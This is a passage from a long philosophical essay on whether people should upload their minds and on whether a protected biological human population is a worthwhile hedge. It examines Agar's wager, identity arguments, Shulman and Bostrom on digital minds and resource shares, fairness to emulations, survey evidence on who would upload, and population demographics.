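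An emulation that runs at an ordinary speed might be safer too. Agar observes that the fastest things our brains do, such as working out where to put a hand to catch a ball, are unconscious. He wonders whether there is a speed above which no thought can be conscious. If there is, some upgrades meant to raise *c* would also raise *p*.

It may be impossible to estimate *c* in advance. According to *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism* (2022), nobody can comprehend beforehand a life without an ordinary body, perhaps joined to other minds. Sato and Ohta briefly argue in their Japanese review of the debate, *マインド・アップローディングを選ぶことは合理的か* ("Is it rational to choose mind uploading?", 2024), that a rational choice is still possible. One way to make it may be to use the formula, since a person who cannot estimate *c* may still have an opinion about whether it would be at least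 a quarter greater than *a*.

### The dying person's wager

Agar makes an exception for some of the terminally ill. If uploading arrives before life extension, he accepts that it could be rational for them, because they may have little or nothing to lose. In *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, Gäb (2023) also makes an exception for a patient who is offered a scan on the last day of life. Gäb thinks the patient cannot know whether any of the emulation's experiences would be the patient's own, because no theory explains what makes an experience one person's rather than another's. He calls the upload "a shot in the dark", but when asked whether the patient should accept, he still answers "Probably yes". The patient doesn't need a good estimate of *p*, because when *a* is close to zero, almost any chance of survival is enough.

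Even a dying person can have something to lose by uploading, because some outcomes may be worse than death. In a LessWrong discussion of Agar's paper, a commenter describes one that his table leaves out, in which a sadist copies the upload millions of times and tortures the copies. Refusing to upload rules this out. A dying person who thought such abuse likely enough, compared with a good life as an upload, should refuse even with an hour to live.

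The exception for dying people may also cover far more people than Agar suggests. Unless medicine stops ageing, everyone who doesn't die suddenly will eventually be in that position. Michael Hauskeller makes a similar objection in a review of Agar's book, quoted in a LessWrong post introducing the paper. He argues that refusing to upload is not a safe bet for mortals, and he finds it curious that Agar relies on such optimism about life extension.

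Agar answers that life extension will probably come before uploading. Danaher replies that this forecast is of little use to a patient, who needs to know which of the two technologies exists. If only uploading exists, the patient could take a treatment that adds a few months of life and hope for a cure, but that is also a gamble. If both routes would lead to equally long and good lives, the patient should take the one more likely to succeed, and an 80% chance that uploading works is much better than a 10% chance that a cure arrives in time.

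People who are still healthy can also upload later. In the table's second row, with *p* at 0.2, someone who uploads at once can expect 800 years, and someone who lives out the forty years first can expect 840. Waiting is better unless there is more than about a one-in-twenty chance that an accident or sudden illness will prevent the upload.

### Levy's objections and Agar's reply

In *Searle's Wager* (2011), Neil Levy criticised the version of the argument in Agar's book *Humanity's End* (2010), where Agar wrote that the wager requires only a non-zero probability that Searle is right. Levy replied that a rule against doing anything that might cause death cannot guide anyone, because it forbids too many actions. Crossing the road is one of the examples Danaher reports. Brain implants are a more awkward example for Agar because he is willing to accept them, yet they might also end consciousness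 if the brain is not made of parts that surgeons can safely replace one by one.

Levy also argues that uploading is less likely to entail death than Agar recognizes. According to Danaher, Levy suggests that losing consciousness might not be death if a person is fundamentally an organism, at least on some modified version of that view. Agar found this puzzling, and it is hard to see how it helps, since destructive uploading destroys the organism. Even if a person could survive without experience, few people would want to.

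Another objection is that Agar measures losses and gains from different points of view. He considers what ageless people of the future could lose by uploading, but judges what they could gain by the desires of people today. Levy's example, which Danaher retells, is a choice between £1 million for certain and a 1% chance of £150 million. Most people would take the million, but someone who already has many millions might prefer the gamble. Similarly, people who are already ageless and enhanced may want what only uploading can give.

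Agar's published reply, *On the irrationality of mind-uploading* (2012), concedes the first point, though his 2011 article had already accepted that a tiny probability of death would not be enough. By Danaher's account, he now holds that the chance of death must be high enough to take seriously, and he defends this with a principle of epistemic modesty. Under this principle, if people who disagree with you have equally good access to the facts and no ulterior motive, you should take seriously the possibility that they are right. He then imagines an omniscient being who offers you a bet that pays a little money if your central philosophical beliefs are true and kills you if they are false. Agar is fairly sure that everything is physical, but he wouldn't take that bet on it.

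Danaher objects that this merely restates the wager. A bigger problem is that the prize is too small. At a 1% risk of death, the bet is worth taking only if the money makes the rest of your life more than 1% better, and a small sum doesn't. Someone who refused the bet might accept the same risk for several more lifetimes. The example shows that philosophers should admit some doubt, but it cannot show that the doubt outweighs a large gain.

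Modesty could still raise *p* well above 20%. Someone who took the 54.2% from the PhilPapers survey as their own probability of death would need *c* to be about 2.2 times *a* to break even. Some of that majority were presumably worried about identity failure, which is not in Agar's table. A person who assigned 20% to consciousness failure and another 20% to identity failure would have a break-even ratio of 1.67.

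That figure counts an identity failure as a total loss to the person. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, disagrees. He thinks uploading preserves a person as a type, much as a novel survives the burning of one copy, and that saving the type may be worth losing the individual. If someone valued preserving their type half as much as their own survival, the ratio would fall from 1.67 to 1.43. A person might also reasonably accept gradual replacement but refuse scanning and copying, since Weber (2025), in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, defends the view that we could survive only the first.

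Agar answers the complaint about points of view by saying that Kurzweil's expanded minds might lose their individuality and have values quite alien to ours. Levy had compared developing the technology now to learning bridge in one's fifties, with no present interest in it, because one may enjoy it in retirement. Agar thinks the comparison fails because a retired person still lives a recognisably human life. He thus returns to the argument that *c* might be less than *a*, which doesn't depend on the risk of death.

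### Refusal, the hedge and a ban

If Agar is right, the hedge does very little for the people who upload. It lets them take a bet they should decline, and if they lose, their deaths were avoidable. The people it protects are those who decline to upload, who were never at risk from uploading itself. They may still be at risk from the uploads, since Agar sees little chance of a stable compact between the two groups. Making uploading voluntary doesn't answer this objection, because he expects many people to upload even though it is irrational, and he doubts that tests could tell them beforehand whether an emulation thinks.

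A defender of the hedge can accept all this, because people who refuse to upload would preserve conscious humanity whether or not they needed protection for their own sake. The complaint about avoidable deaths is serious only if there is a better way to avoid them, and the obvious candidate is to prevent anyone from uploading. Agar doesn't go that far, but he recommends caution in artificial intelligence research and thinks that if uploading looks like a bad bet, we should encourage researchers to avoid the more dangerous paths.

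A ban would impose one disputed view on everyone. People who expected to survive uploading would have to die in the ordinary way because others believed uploading would kill them. A ban also could not save the terminally ill. If a thousand dying people want to upload and *p* is 0.2, all of them die under a ban, while permission gives a four-in-five chance that all of them live.

Supporters of a ban could reply that governments already stop willing adults from buying unproven treatments, and don't wait until experts agree that a treatment is deadly. That is a fair precedent for protecting healthy people, who have a lot to lose. But many of these governments relax their rules for patients who have run out of alternatives, and Agar himself makes a similar exception.

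A law could therefore allow uploading only near the end of an ordinary life. If uploading turned out to be death, each person would lose months instead of decades. People would also have had time to raise biological children, so conscious humanity could continue without anyone having to refuse uploading for good. While people still age, this fits the wager better than a ban does. But in the ageless world that Agar expects, hardly anyone would reach the end of an ordinary life, so the law would forbid almost everyone from uploading.

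## The case that the hedge is not worth its cost

Agar thinks uploading could kill people who had every reason to go on living, but the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth thinks far more people will die because they refuse to upload. If he is right, the hedge protects people from a danger that doesn't exist and encourages some of them to die needlessly. Critics who are less certain than Hayworth can still object that a protected population would use resources that might support many more emulations, and that protecting it might require laws that treat emulations unfairly.

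### Why some people see little to hedge against

In *Killed by bad philosophy*, Hayworth (2010) describes a man with an aneurysm deep in his brain. Surgeons could reach it by cooling him to 10°C and stopping his blood for an hour, but his neurons would send no signals during that time. The man believes nobody can come back from an hour without brain activity, so he declines, and the aneurysm kills him. Surgeons have actually performed this operation since the late 1950s, and there are hundreds of reports of patients who went on to live well. Hayworth is "virtually certain" that our grandchildren will say we died of bad philosophy too, because we could have preserved our brains for uploading and didn't.

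Hayworth's argument depends on separating two things that people call the self. One is our experience from moment to moment, and the other is our store of memories, skills and habits of reaction, which lies mostly in the connections between neurons. He argues that very little in momentary experience is unique to anyone, since two people standing in the same corner of a room see almost the same thing. Momentary experience is also a poor guide to what we have lost. A hiker alone in the woods could have a stroke that destroyed his understanding of speech and not notice until his wife spoke to him at home. Hayworth therefore thinks that the feeling of a unique "me", present at every moment, is an illusion, like the impression that we see our whole field of vision sharply when only a small patch in the middle is sharp. He thinks the memory store makes a person unique, and that a good emulation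 would have it.

The weakest premise is that a person is their memory store. Hayworth concedes that science cannot establish this and that each of us must decide what counts as our "true self". If we choose momentary experience instead, he says, death becomes meaningless, because we share that kind of experience with everyone. But he says little about bodily accounts of identity. Those accounts also predict that the surgical patient survives, because he wakes up with the brain he had before. His recovery refutes only the idea that brain activity must never stop.

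Hayworth also imagines a man called John who agrees to step into a machine that makes a perfect copy of him. Beforehand, John says it makes no difference which of the two resulting Johns a researcher pricks with a pin. Afterwards, the John about to be pricked is afraid and the other is relieved. Hayworth concludes that evolution has made us illogical about the self. A critic could just as well conclude that the two Johns are now different people, each with good reason to care about what happens to his own body.

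Robin Hanson reaches a similar verdict by treating the brain as an organ. An artificial heart works because the body needs a heart only to pump blood, and most of what goes on inside a heart cell is irrelevant to that. A brain cell's job is to send signals and to change its internal state when signals arrive. Hanson holds that a person is the pattern of signals in a brain, so hardware that did the same job would produce the same pattern and therefore the same person. The weak step is the one from the same signals to the same person. An artificial heart doesn't need to feel anything, but a brain has experiences, and a biological theorist denies that reproducing the signals would reproduce them.

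The best-known support for Hanson's premise is the neuron-replacement thought experiment that Chalmers uses. Mogensen (2024), in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, calls this perhaps the strongest argument that consciousness doesn't depend on what a system is made of, but maintains that it can be resisted. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) gives a simpler version, which starts from the claim that replacing one neuron makes a negligible change and so leaves consciousness as it was. A biological theorist can reject that first step, since billions of negligible losses could add up to a total loss.

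### Whether a scan is worse than gradual replacement

Many people would trust gradual replacement but think that scanning a brain produces only a copy. In *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, Wiley and Koene (2016) argue that these opinions are inconsistent. Their argument uses an intermediate case in which tiny devices learn the behaviour of every neuron in a brain and then take over from all of them at once.

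Wiley and Koene first compare this instant replacement with a scan, assuming that both methods produce artificial brains identical to the last atom. The main remaining difference is distance. A scanned brain might be rebuilt across the room, whereas the devices sit beside the neurons they replace, though still 10 to 100 microns away. Anyone who thinks distance matters must therefore name the distance at which survival turns into death, or say that a brain built at some intermediate distance is part old person and part new. Wiley and Koene find both options absurd.

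Wiley and Koene then compare instant with gradual replacement, which differ in speed. Even gradual replacement would be fast. The devices would have to replace 10,000 neurons every second to finish in a hundred days, and a million every second to finish in one. Here too, a critic must either set an arbitrary speed limit or accept that a person can partly survive. They conclude that gradual replacement and scanning either both preserve the person or both kill them.

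They admit that their argument doesn't show whether a person survives both scanning and gradual replacement or neither. They favour survival because we call a thousand printed copies the same book, but someone who is sure that a scan kills could accept the argument and reject gradual replacement too. In a later article, Wiley bases identity on the memories a person has at a given moment and doesn't require an unbroken stream of consciousness. This view is close to Hayworth's and depends on the same disputed premise.

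The weakest step in the joint argument is the claim that the speed of replacement makes no difference. Weber replies in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* that it matters for ordinary objects. If a garage replaces your car's parts over many years, you still have your old car, but if it scraps every part overnight and assembles the same model from new ones, you have a new car. Weber's explanation is that an object lasts only if its own earlier parts mostly produce its later states. In his example, an object has 100 parts, and a new part takes three units of time to become established. After ten units, there are 97 established parts if one part is replaced per unit, 85 if five are, and 70 if ten are. If all 100 parts are replaced at once, no established parts remain.

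Weber's reply shows that it can be reasonable to prefer gradual uploading, although he accepts that this preference commits him to a threshold, perhaps a vague one. But his reply doesn't show that the difference is worth caring about. The owner of the rebuilt car can still do everything she did with the old one, and an optimist could say the same about people.

Even if Wiley and Koene are right, their argument does not weaken the case for the hedge. If either all the uploading methods preserve the person or none do, a society gains nothing by using several, and only people who have not uploaded are safe from a mistake.

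Hayworth's argument, like Wiley and Koene's, is mainly about identity. All three assume that a good emulation would be conscious. Their arguments are therefore most likely to reassure functionalists who worry about being copied, and those people already had little reason to want a protected population. Hanson addresses consciousness, but his argument depends on the premise biological theorists reject.

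### What digital minds could do with the same resources

A critic who has doubts about uploading might still think the hedge is not worth the resources it uses. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They list nine ways digital minds could become super-beneficiaries, three of which would apply to ordinary emulations.

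- Emulations could reproduce as fast as someone could pay for the hardware, and each copy would be an adult from the start.
- They could be cheap to keep, since virtual goods cost less than houses and cars, and software doesn't fall ill. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy one human needs for a month might run ten digital minds for a year. The same energy would then buy 120 times as much life.
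- They could run thousands of times faster than a brain, perhaps millions, and so live through thousands of years in one. Faster hardware costs more, but it lets a digital person turn money into extra life in a way that no human can.

The other six depend more on redesigning the mind. Engineers could remove the boredom that wears pleasures out. They might also create pleasures as intense as the worst pains. Shulman and Bostrom suspect that evolution never did this because an animal can lose all its future offspring in a few moments in a fire, while no single meal matters nearly as much. Digital minds could have wishes that are very easy to satisfy, or unusually strong ones. They could have more knowledge, deeper friendships and greater achievements than any human. They could also be much larger or smaller than human minds, since it would be an odd coincidence if our size were the most efficient.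 These changes suit minds built from scratch better than uploads, because Shulman and Bostrom warn that remaking a human psyche too radically might destroy personal identity, which people who upload hope to keep.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, raises objections to this list. The ability to reproduce quickly would make digital minds numerous, but it wouldn't make any of them more efficient. Little besides the falling price of hardware supports the claim that they would be cheap to keep. And a mind that never tired of a pleasure might do nothing else, which would be a poor life on any view that values variety. The doubt about cost is especially serious for emulations, because nobody has run one of a human brain. Still, if digital minds were even a few times cheaper than biological humans, every person in the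 protected population would take the place of several others who might have lived.

### Dividing the resources

Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving them all to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. They rate the third policy about 99.99% as good as the second for a total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of well-being. If well-being is proportional to the resources that digital minds receive, giving up 0.01% of the resources loses about 0.01% of the well-being.

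Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that the third policy may be at least 90% as good as the first from an ordinary human point of view. This depends on how rich the future is. If digital minds made the economy 10,000 times as large as today's, 0.01% of it would equal everything humanity has now. If they made it a million times as large, the same share would be a hundred times what humanity has now. Shulman and Bostrom expect growth of many orders of magnitude.

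That would make humans rich, but the first policy would make them 10,000 times richer. The 90% figure therefore also assumes that the extra wealth would do them very little good. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that the paper never states this assumption, and points out that Bostrom has elsewhere accepted that future humans might find new and expensive ways to be happy.

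A rough calculation shows how much the figure demands. Suppose well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so that each tenfold increase adds the same amount, and suppose it is zero at the income where life is barely worth living. Let *W* be how many times that income each human would have if humans received everything. The third policy is then worth

1 − 4 / log₁₀ *W*

of the first. If *W* is 100 million, the result is only 50%. To reach 90%, *W* has to be 10⁴⁰. The figure is much easier to reach if well-being has a ceiling. If doubling a person's income halves the distance that remains to the ceiling, a *W* of 100,000 is enough.

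So the 90% figure is plausible if people have nearly everything they want. Agar's case for refusing to upload needs much the same assumption. Anyone who defends the hedge by saying that humans would be content with a small share of the future's wealth is also giving those humans a reason not to upload.

The hedge doesn't strictly need the 90% figure, because the share only has to sustain a protected population. If the share *s* is 0.01% of resources, the chance *p* that uploading is death is 0.2, and humans are so inefficient that *b* is close to zero, the formula from the earlier worked example makes the hedge worth having when *V*, the value of conscious humanity's survival, exceeds 0.0004. This makes the hedge look much easier to justify than the earlier threshold of 0.035 did.

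The 0.0004 looks larger when translated into lives, because it is a fraction of the value of an enormous digital civilisation. Suppose the human share of resources supports 80 million people, and a digital mind needs only 1/120 as much as a person. The remaining resources would then support about 96 trillion digital minds, and 0.0004 of their value equals that of about 38 billion good lives, almost five times the present population of the world. Someone who simply adds up well-being will usually reject that loss, though someone who thinks the end of conscious humanity would be among the worst things that could happen may accept it.

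A larger share for humans also means giving up more. In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman suggest several minimum shares for humanity, for reasons of fairness and not as a hedge against uploading. One is a quadrillionth of the accessible universe for each person, or only 0.0008% for 8 billion people. Another, for which they think the case is weaker, gives existing humanity around 10% of all resources. With a 10% share, *V* in the formula would have to exceed 0.4. All of these figures assume that humans keep their share, which may be harder than agreeing on it.

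### The hedge is not a moratorium

Enthusiasts for uploading often stress how many people die while we wait for it. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (Weir 2024) quotes Bostrom's 2005 figure of 150,000 deaths a day, or about 55 million a year. The number is probably higher now, because the world's population is larger and older. These deaths are a powerful objection to a moratorium on uploading until the doubts are resolved, but a much weaker one to the hedge, which lets people upload in the meantime.

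Suppose uploading is available to everyone who would otherwise die, and has an 80% chance of preserving them. During a ten-year moratorium about 550 million people would die, and the expected number whom uploading would have saved is 440 million. If 1% of people refuse under the hedge, about 5.5 million die in the ordinary way over the same period, and the expected number whom uploading would have saved is 4.4 million. Those people could have uploaded and chose not to. Many of them would presumably have refused under any policy, so the hedge is responsible only for the ones it persuades. (People born into the protected population may have less of a choice, which is a separate difficulty.)

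The true death toll of a moratorium would be lower, because many people die suddenly or would never agree to upload. It could be much lower if the dying could have their brains preserved and upload when the moratorium ended. Hayworth believes that a brain set in plastic would last for thousands of years. If he is right and a government offered preservation to everyone, most of those people could wait to upload instead of dying. At present very few people would benefit, since by Hanson's count only about 3,000 have ever signed up to be frozen. A moratorium is also better than the hedge in one respect if uploading turns out to be death, because it saves the healthy people who would have uploaded in the meantime.

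Weir raises a different problem for anyone who counts these deaths. Optimists usually say a person could survive uploading because identity consists only in the continuation of patterns, such as memories and intentions. Weir follows Parfit in arguing that if this is so, survival matters far less than we suppose, which weakens the reason for wanting to upload. On a common version of the pattern view, a person survives as one upload but not as two, since two separate uploads cannot both be identical to the original. But it would be absurd to dread the second copy as if it were death. The pattern view also makes it partly arbitrary how much continuity counts as survival, and nothing of great importance should depend on an arbitrary choice.

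Weir reports an answer from the philosopher Ernest Sosa. A person who loves cubes and learns that they are just solids with six square faces should start to value such solids, and Sosa argues that we should likewise value the patterns that turn out to make us who we are. Weir replies that some discoveries do change what a thing is worth. A person who treasured amethyst because they believed it magically prevented drunkenness would have good reason to value it less on learning that it is ordinary violet quartz. Neither comparison settles how much survival should matter to us. But if Weir is right, optimists who hold the pattern view overstate what people lose under a moratorium, and the much smaller loss from staying biological under the hedge.

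### Fairness to emulations

Most democracies consider it fair for citizens to have equal votes, equal claims on the state and the freedom to have children. Shulman and Bostrom point out that these principles conflict once some citizens can copy themselves. If one emulation copied itself once a month, and every copy did the same, there would be more than 8 billion after 33 months.

If the state pays everyone the same basic income, each new copy of an emulation lowers the payment, which can fall below what a human needs to live while still being enough to run an emulation. If the state spends its money where it does the most good, nearly all of it goes to emulations, because the sum that keeps a human alive for a day might keep an emulation running for a year. Equal votes give the more numerous emulations control of the government, including its power over taxes and property. The state could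 limit copying, but most people would call a similar limit on human parents a violation of their freedom. A society therefore cannot keep all of these principles in their usual form and also guarantee its biological humans a living.

Giving biological humans privileges, as Moravec's plan does, would be the easiest way to protect them, but it would wrong emulations if emulations are people. Shulman and Bostrom defend a principle of substrate non-discrimination, under which two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if they are made of different things. A companion principle extends this to beings that came into existence in different ways. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They allow that very alien minds might deserve different treatment, but say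 emulations are too much like us for this exception to apply. Humans also could not easily claim to be only putting their own community first, since emulations would be among their colleagues and friends.

If uploading preserves people, an emulation without a vote is a citizen who lost it by making a medical decision. If uploading fails only to preserve identity, the emulation is a new person who never made that decision but has just as strong a claim to a vote. The privileges would wrong no one only if emulations felt nothing. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* notes that the principle doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to beings with the same conscious experience. Someone certain that consciousness required neurons could accept the principle and still deny emulations any rights. But people who want a hedge are not certain. If they put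 the chance that emulations are unconscious at 20%, they must accept an 80% chance that unfair laws would wrong billions of people.

Defenders of the hedge can reply that equal moral status does not always require equal treatment. Many countries pay disabled people benefits that others cannot claim, and few people think this unfair, because the recipients need more to live on. The forum post suggests that states could pay biological humans a higher basic income for the same reason. This is a good reply as long as emulations also have enough. In a severe shortage, paying one human's income might leave 120 emulations without theirs, and an appeal to need would then favour the emulations. The higher payment is easier to defend if the protected population is small or the society is very rich.

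A defender can also say that rules about copying need not single out emulations. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Governments would surely restrict this, perhaps by issuing permits or requiring parents to set aside enough money for each child. If humans could duplicate themselves, constitutions would probably make the duplicates share one vote, so that nobody could win an election by making the most copies. Rules we would accept for ourselves in those circumstances do not discriminate against emulations. Shulman and Bostrom add that a state might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, because otherwise people would have a reason to keep making them. Even so, an innocent copy would have less of a vote than other adults because of something its creator did.

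The hedge might also be acceptable as a compromise. Shulman and Bostrom note that most people think it right to protect minorities that are expensive to support, with examples ranging from the elderly to white rhinos and the British royal family. People could agree, before uploading under the hedge, to leave land and income for those who stay biological. Their agreement would carry some moral weight, though it is less clear that it would bind copies made centuries later.

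Designers could make the arrangement more secure by building digital minds that want to uphold it. Shulman and Bostrom think this may be permissible, partly because a programmer who builds a mind from nothing has to give it some preferences. That reason doesn't apply to emulations, which already have the preferences of the people they came from. Editing them to be loyal to biological humans would be more like tampering with an adult's mind than raising a child. Without such editing, those humans would have to rely on laws and promises that a majority of emulations could change.

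## Whether enough people would stay if uploading is voluntary

If a government lets each person choose whether to upload, it cannot also guarantee that a minimum number of people, such as ten million, will stay biological. To guarantee a minimum, it would have to stop people from uploading once the biological population fell to that number, and uploading would then no longer be voluntary for them. Enough people may choose to stay anyway, but if they don't, defenders of the hedge must give up either the free choice or the minimum.

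It is reasonable to hope that enough people would stay in the first generation. If 99% of 8 billion people uploaded, 80 million would remain, about as many as live in Germany. Whether enough would stay after that is less certain, because the population has to replace itself while its members remain free to upload, and someone who uploads destructively can't come back.

### What people say they would do

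There is little evidence about what people would choose, and it concerns a technology that nobody has seen. *Our Futures in Mind Uploading* (Thornton, Lang and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 128 people, mostly recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They spent about 71 minutes on the stories of two uploaded men, told with clips from a television comedy and a video game. Afterwards, 38% said they would upload if their body were dying, and many others were unsure. In a 2020 survey of 82 people, just over a quarter said they would upload and almost twice as many said they would not.

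The two surveys are weak evidence for Thornton and colleagues' conclusion that people have become more favourable to uploading. The clips may have influenced the later group, the study had no control group, and the samples were so small that chance could explain much of the 12-point gap between them.

Many participants had reservations that new technology might not remove. Most worried that an upload would not truly be them, and only 28% would accept surviving as a copy. When Thornton and colleagues offered a choice between living forever and a fixed extension of life, around a quarter wanted neither. Some had religious reasons, and others accepted death as part of nature, including one who saw "a charm in becoming compost". In the PhilPapers survey, 41.3% of philosophers said they would not choose immortality. Such people might stay biological even if they were sure that uploading works.

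Willingness to upload may also depend on wealth. *Wealthy Americans will go to the extreme to live longer* (Mikhail, 2023) describes a survey of over 3,000 Americans by a consulting firm and a venture capital firm. In households with incomes above $250,000 a year, 41% said they would download their brain onto a computer to live forever, compared with 19% in households with incomes below $50,000. The question was worded as if the download would work, so the figures probably overstate how many would do it if it might fail. They might also understate future demand, if poorer people said no partly because they assumed they could never afford it.

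Psychologists have mostly studied whether people approve of uploading, not whether they want to do it. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reported four studies with 952 participants. In the basic story, tiny machines gradually upload a scientist, whose body collapses before he wakes up inside a computer. Participants who cared about moral purity, or who were more easily disgusted by sexual matters, were more likely to condemn him. Those who feared death or knew a lot of science fiction were more likely to approve. It made no important difference whether the mind went into a computer, an android or a chimpanzee, or whether the scientist's body died.

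Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023), in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, gave a similar story to 1,007 people and measured their approval on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.58 among people who believed in no afterlife, 4.21 among the uncertain and 3.91 among believers. These differences are modest, and even believers averaged close to the middle of the scale. About two-thirds of those recruited were atheists or agnostics, so a globally representative sample would probably approve less. In the story, the scientist wakes up, but a real person would have to decide without knowing whether they would.

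If people's approval of uploading predicts whether they would do it, secular people would leave first and many of those who stayed would come from religious communities. The young might also leave before the old. The LessWrong post *Study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload* quotes the 2018 paper's finding that older people condemned uploading more than younger people did. That would be bad for the hedge, since old people who stay will not have more children. People may grow more hostile to uploading as they age, or today's old people may have grown up with less science fiction. If the second explanation is right, opposition will decline as they die.

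Opinions could also shift once emulations exist. The first people to upload will mostly be enthusiasts, and one practitioner surveyed by McKenzie and colleagues pointed out that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would remain enthusiastic. People still deciding would therefore hear glowing reports. Thornton and colleagues' participants were most attracted to being there for loved ones after death, and many people who are indifferent to immortality might upload for a husband or a child. Fear would hold others back. Thornton's participants worried most about mental abuse or torture, and McKenzie and colleagues note that the danger of running on a system someone else controls is more alarming to people who think the emulation would really be them.

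### Leaving before and after having children

Thornton and colleagues asked about people whose bodies were dying, and uploading such people would hardly affect the size of the biological population. Suppose the population is steady at 8 billion, everyone lives to 80, and everyone uploads in the last month of life. About 100 million people upload each year, all of whom would soon have died anyway. After 80 years there are as many emulations as biological humans, and after a thousand years there are 100 billion emulations, even if none of them makes copies. There are still 8 billion biological humans, so the hedge keeps its full value.

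The result is quite different if people upload when they are young. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself, slightly more than two because more boys are born than girls and some children die before they can become parents. If women have *f* children on average and a share *q* of each generation uploads before becoming parents, the population holds steady or grows when

*f*(1 − *q*) ≥ 2.1.

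If women have three children each and 30% of those children leave, 2.1 per woman remain, which is just enough to keep the population stable. The next table shows what happens over ten generations, or roughly 250 to 300 years, assuming men and women leave at the same rate.

| Children per woman | Leave before parenthood | Children who remain | Population after ten generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0% | 1.5 | 3.5% of the original |
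| 2.1 | 10% | 1.89 | 35% |
| 3 | 30% | 2.1 | 100% |
| 3 | 40% | 1.8 | 21% |
| 5 | 15% | 4.25 | about 1,150 times the original |

The first row may be the most worrying. Women in many rich countries now have about 1.5 children, and at that rate a protected population of 80 million would fall below 3 million in ten generations even if nobody uploaded. So family size matters as much as the number of people who leave, and any plan that relies on three or more children per woman would be especially demanding for women.

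Parents who uploaded at 45, after having their children, would not reduce the number of births, but the biological population would lose many of its most experienced doctors and engineers. Non-destructive uploading would not reduce births either, since the original person could still have children.

If medicine stopped ageing, as Agar expects, people would have no natural moment to upload and might do so at any time over the centuries. If 1% of them uploaded each year and nobody had children, 37% of the population would remain after a century and 1% after about 460 years. One birth a year for every hundred people would replace those who left, and that is less than the world's present birth rate. But people with centuries ahead of them might put off having children for a long time.

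### How many people the insurance needs

The answer depends on what the survivors have to be able to do. Avoiding inbreeding takes surprisingly few people. Geneticists measure the risk with the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised, randomly mating population that would lose genetic variety at the same rate as the real one. It is usually well below the number of people alive, since some are too old to have children and some families are much larger than others. With an effective size of *N*, the share of genetic variety that remains after *t* generations is

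(1 − 1/2*N*)ᵗ.

A population with an effective size of 50 keeps 67% of its genetic variety over forty generations, or about a thousand years, and one with an effective size of 500 keeps 96%. A traditional rule in conservation biology sets the minimum effective size at 50 to avoid severe inbreeding in the short term and 500 to stay adaptable in the long term. Some biologists now recommend doubling both numbers.

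Studies of hypothetical voyages to other stars give estimates specifically for humans. In 2014 the anthropologist Cameron Smith calculated that a voyage of about five generations should start with 14,000 to 44,000 people, and he recommended 40,000, including 23,400 of reproductive age. In 2018 Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi simulated a voyage of 6,300 years and found that 98 people could be enough. The estimates differ so much mainly because Smith wanted a generous margin of safety, while the simulated crew followed strict rules about how many children to have and with whom. Ninety-eight people could hardly preserve conscious humanity if they chose their own partners and were free to leave.

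These voyagers could never get help or new members from outside. A protected population on Earth could store frozen embryos, and people who had planned to upload could join it if they changed their minds before the scan. A population in the millions would have no genetic problem.

A technical civilisation needs far more people, because it needs specialists. Suppose one worker in 100,000 has some rare but necessary skill. A country of ten million people, half of whom work, has about fifty such workers, and a settlement of 40,000 probably has none. Countries of about ten million, such as Sweden and Portugal, have good hospitals and universities, but they buy chips, medicines and machinery from a world of more than 8 billion. A protected population that bought these goods from emulations would depend on the emulations.

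No one knows how small an economy could be and still make everything a modern society uses. A farming population could survive with far fewer specialists and still preserve human experience. But many of its children might die of curable diseases, and it would be unlikely to discover whether emulations were conscious. A larger population would be safer, but in the earlier worked example, raising the share who stay from 1% to 10% made the hedge ten times as hard to justify.

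Numbers also matter if the survivors are supposed to grow back into a large civilisation. At a growth rate *r*, ten million people become 8 billion in

ln(800) / ln(1 + *r*)

years, which is about 670 years at 1% a year and 340 years at 2%. These are short periods in the history of a species, so a population of ten million could secure most of what matters to someone who cares about the very long future. But the world's population has grown by 2% a year only briefly, around the 1960s. Sustaining that rate for more than three centuries would require large families in every generation and enough land to feed them, and the emulations might be using the land.

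### Communities that have kept apart

The Amish, a Christian group in North America that restricts its use of modern technology, show that a small community can keep most of its children inside a much richer society. According to *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026), from the Young Center for Anabaptist and Pietist Studies at Elizabethtown College, there were about 421,200 Amish in June 2026, up 32% from 2017. Families have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of the children join the church as young adults. Very few outsiders join, so almost all the growth comes from children born to Amish families.

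With five children and 15% leaving (the last row of the table above), each generation is about twice as large as the one before, which fits the profile's estimate that the population doubles about every 20 years. The Amish could lose 58% of their young people and still replace themselves. A population of ten million that doubled every 20 years would reach 8 billion in about 190 years.

The comparison is encouraging, but young Amish people who leave get an ordinary American life, and they will age and die just as they would have at home. Young people in a protected population might be turning down a thousand years of life, and perhaps the company of grandparents who had already uploaded. Nobody knows whether 85% of them would still stay. The Amish also sell to their neighbours, use their hospitals and rely on their police, and the hedge is supposed to avoid that kind of dependence.

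The profile includes only groups that travel by horse and buggy. A congregation that started using cars would drop out of the figures even if all its children stayed. A protected population of biological humans could likewise shrink without anyone leaving if it tolerated artificial neurons.

Some indigenous peoples live in much stricter isolation. India forbids outsiders to go within five nautical miles of North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal. The islanders attack most people who land there, and killed an American missionary in 2018. They have survived as a people, though outsiders' guesses at their number range from a few dozen to a few hundred. India can enforce the rule more easily because the island is remote and has little that anyone else wants.

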